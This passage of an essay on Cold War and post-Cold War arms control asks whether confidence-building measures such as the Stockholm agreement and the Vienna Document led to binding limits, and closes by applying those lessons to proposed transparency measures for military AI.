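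The force-reduction talks ended in 1989 without an agreement, although the two sides had been notifying each other of exercises for fourteen years. The CFE negotiations covered much the same subject and produced a treaty in about twenty months. Trust built slowly through notices and visits would not explain such sudden progress. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, finds no evidence that the Helsinki measures led to the CFE Treaty, and credits the political change of the late 1980s instead. But he thinks communication measures, especially the Stockholm agreement, helped make that change possible.

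### What changed in Moscow

For its first eighteen months, the Stockholm conference was deadlocked over its purpose. NATO wanted notices and inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 19 August 1986, the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference that his government could agree to on-site inspections (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*). The two sides reached agreement a month later. NATO had to accept higher thresholds for notice than it wanted, but its military advisers thought this would make little difference (Los Angeles Times, *Europe Security Pact Approved*).

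*Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) traces the Soviet concession to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator at the conference, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. This suggests that the communication measures and the limits had a common cause. Leaders who wanted better relations with the West made concessions in several negotiations at once. In January 1986, eight months before the Stockholm conference ended, Gorbachev proposed removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

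The dates also make it unlikely that experience with inspections built the trust needed for the INF Treaty. The Stockholm rules took effect on 1 January 1987. That March, the United States proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and place, and the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting (National Security Archive 2019). The two sides could hardly have learned much from two months of Stockholm inspections. The decision to allow them may have mattered more, because Gorbachev had already overruled his generals to accept foreign inspectors in principle. The four years between Stockholm and the CFE Treaty left more time for habits to form, but by 1990 communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact was breaking up.

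Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* makes the best case for the Stockholm conference, using British, French and American archives. In late 1983 the Soviets walked out of the missile talks, and the talks on strategic weapons and on forces in Central Europe stopped too, which left Stockholm as the only East-West arms negotiation. At France's urging, foreign ministers attended the opening in January 1984. The Soviet minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed there with his American counterpart to resume the talks on forces in Central Europe, so a meeting about communication measures restarted a negotiation about limits.

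That negotiation still produced nothing, which shows how much depended on having a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement. When Gorbachev, who did want one, took office, a conference was already in session and the West had made proposals there. Without the conference, he might have needed longer to show that he meant to change Soviet policy. It probably helped more by being available at the right moment than by gradually building trust.

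### Talking while arming

The same history gives critics some support. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and hundreds of thousands protested in cities such as London and Bonn. Kosaka reports that Western European governments valued the planned Stockholm conference partly because it would show the public that they were working on arms control. Moscow, for its part, hoped to use the conference to obstruct the missiles, which began to arrive in late 1983, about two months before the conference opened.

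Western governments were therefore doing roughly what critics of communication measures describe, but this did not prevent a limit. The INF Treaty banned those missiles four years later. Talks can take the place of a limit only if a limit is achievable, and none was in 1983.

The 1990s are better evidence for the critics' view, because the two largest nuclear powers were no longer enemies and limits were easier to get. Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that many Americans who had campaigned for binding treaties during the Cold War changed their approach in that decade. They decided that voluntary transparency and American help in securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons would reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties, which took years to negotiate and then needed Senate approval. In 1996 Marie-France Desjardins warned of "the risks of overselling the process" in the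 subtitle of her study of confidence-building measures.

The next American administration, under George W. Bush, considered formal arms control unnecessary, and dangerous if it limited American weapons. When Barack Obama wanted treaties again, New START proved harder to negotiate and ratify than his supporters had hoped. Gallagher mainly blames opponents of any constraint on American power, who deliberately weakened the expertise and political support that treaties need. She thinks arms control supporters unintentionally helped these opponents by proposing only measures they thought could win approval at home.

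Voluntary measures could plausibly crowd out treaties, because a country that stops negotiating treaties loses people who know how to do it. But the voluntary programmes of the 1990s paid for the destruction of missiles and submarines, and governments also concluded binding treaties in that decade, including bans on chemical weapons and landmines. George W. Bush might have rejected formal arms control even if its supporters had spent the 1990s demanding it.

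Gallagher's history also gives reason to doubt that cooperation builds on itself. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences, in 1972, provoked a campaign in the United States by people who thought the Soviets were using arms control to get ahead, rather than creating momentum for deeper cuts. Since even a binding limit can provoke such a reaction, a successful hotline or notice of exercises does not guarantee a treaty.

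### The Vienna Document

The CSCE, which later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), built the Stockholm rules into the Vienna Document of 1990. The document added a yearly exchange of information about armed forces, and OSCE members last revised it in 2011.

Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 but went on exchanging information and accepting inspections under the Vienna Document. For about fifteen years, Russia and NATO therefore had communication measures without working limits on Russian forces. This was a chance for the measures to lead to new limits, but consultations on conventional arms control among 36 countries in 2010 and 2011 did not produce a new treaty. Worsening relations are the obvious reason, but this does little to defend the measures, because they are meant for countries that distrust each other.

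The document itself became outdated. Kühn pointed out in 2018 that a government could split a large exercise into several smaller ones under separate commands, so that none was big enough to require notice. It could also avoid giving advance notice by calling a sudden "snap exercise", much as the Stockholm rules had allowed. The document did not cover naval forces or modern long-range missiles.

In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the Ukrainian government used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand an explanation. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours, and invaded later that month. Zagorski argues that a government gives others a warning when it starts evading such measures, and that this apparently happened before the invasion. A warning helps the intended victim prepare, but it could not have stopped this war, which did not start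 from a misunderstanding. Zagorski argues that limits cannot prevent a deliberate war either.

The war ended what remained of both kinds of agreement. In early 2024, Zagorski described the Vienna Document as not operational. Russia had completed its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day.

Zagorski agrees with the researcher Benjamin Schaller that communication measures need "a minimum level of trust" before they can create more, because a government that expects the worst may treat a notice as a trick and an announced exercise as cover for an attack. In November 1983, eight years after Helsinki, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet military even though Moscow had received various reassurances. Zagorski thinks this brought Europe close to war, but Kosaka notes that, according to much recent research, a nuclear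 war was unlikely.

### Adding AI to the Vienna Document

Some people still see the Vienna Document as a model for AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, proposes applying several of the document's chapters to weapons that use AI (*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

States already have to tell each other about their defence plans, and under his proposal they would also report what they spend on military AI, which AI-equipped weapons they plan to buy, and how their doctrine is changing. The document also gives each state a point of contact for dangerous military incidents. If a drone strayed over a border because its navigation software failed, its owner could use this contact to explain. A state that fields a new type of major weapon also has to demonstrate it to the other members, and it could show them a self-driving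 armoured vehicle without revealing the software.

Because of the war in Ukraine, Miotto does not expect the members to update the document soon. He suggests that they adopt the measures voluntarily and that countries elsewhere copy them. As encouragement, he cites sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security that the OSCE adopted between 2013 and 2016, a period that included Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Those measures show that rivals can reach some agreements even when relations are bad. But they have not led to a limit on cyber weapons, perhaps because such a limit would be very hard to verify.

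The proposal resembles Helsinki more than Stockholm. Miotto leaves out software inspections, which he thinks states would refuse, and the observation of military activities, which he considers too intrusive. These omissions make the proposal easier to accept, but compulsory inspection was the part of the Stockholm agreement that later weapons treaties could use. A government could show visitors a self-driving vehicle every year without getting any closer to a way to check how the vehicle selects targets. The proposal also excludes warships because the Vienna Document does not cover them, so it would not help with American and Chinese vessels at sea.

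### What to watch in military AI

European history suggests three ways that communication and limits could be related. Communication could lead to limits, it could replace them, or the state of relations could determine both. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| | Communication leads to limits | Communication replaces limits | Relations determine both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Officials agree on which incidents to report, then on ways to check the reports | The channel stays vague, and both governments present it as proof that they are acting | It is active while the two get along and goes quiet when they quarrel |
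| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, up to 2028 | States that joined the voluntary texts push for a binding rule | Those states say the voluntary texts make a binding rule unnecessary | States change position when their governments change, whatever they have signed |
| A new limit on military AI | It comes while relations are still poor, and uses definitions or checks from earlier measures | It fails although the main military powers had been close to accepting it | It comes soon after a thaw or a change of leader |

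So far the American record fits the last column best. The Trump administration turned down the voluntary principles at A Coruña and voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. A government looking for an easy substitute for a treaty would have signed the principles, since they added little to what American forces were already supposed to do. The American dialogue with China could still become a substitute if Washington starts citing it as a reason to oppose rules in Geneva.

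The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons is harder to classify. It came a year after Xi agreed to reopen military channels, the order one would expect if communication leads to limits. But the same easing of tension could have produced both steps, and the two leaders gave up almost nothing by making the promise.

A scheduled review would be an early sign that a measure could lead further. The Helsinki measures were weak, but the follow-up meetings let members regularly ask for more, and they agreed on what to negotiate at Stockholm even when relations were close to their worst. If the rules for the AI incident channel set a date for deciding whether to add new types of incident, or to let the other side examine logs, officials would have to discuss stricter terms even if their leaders had lost interest. China and the United States could also tie the channel to talks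 on a limit, as NATO did when it insisted on force-reduction talks alongside the Helsinki conference. Linking the two did not produce a limit for many years, but it made it harder for either side to claim that announcing exercises was enough.
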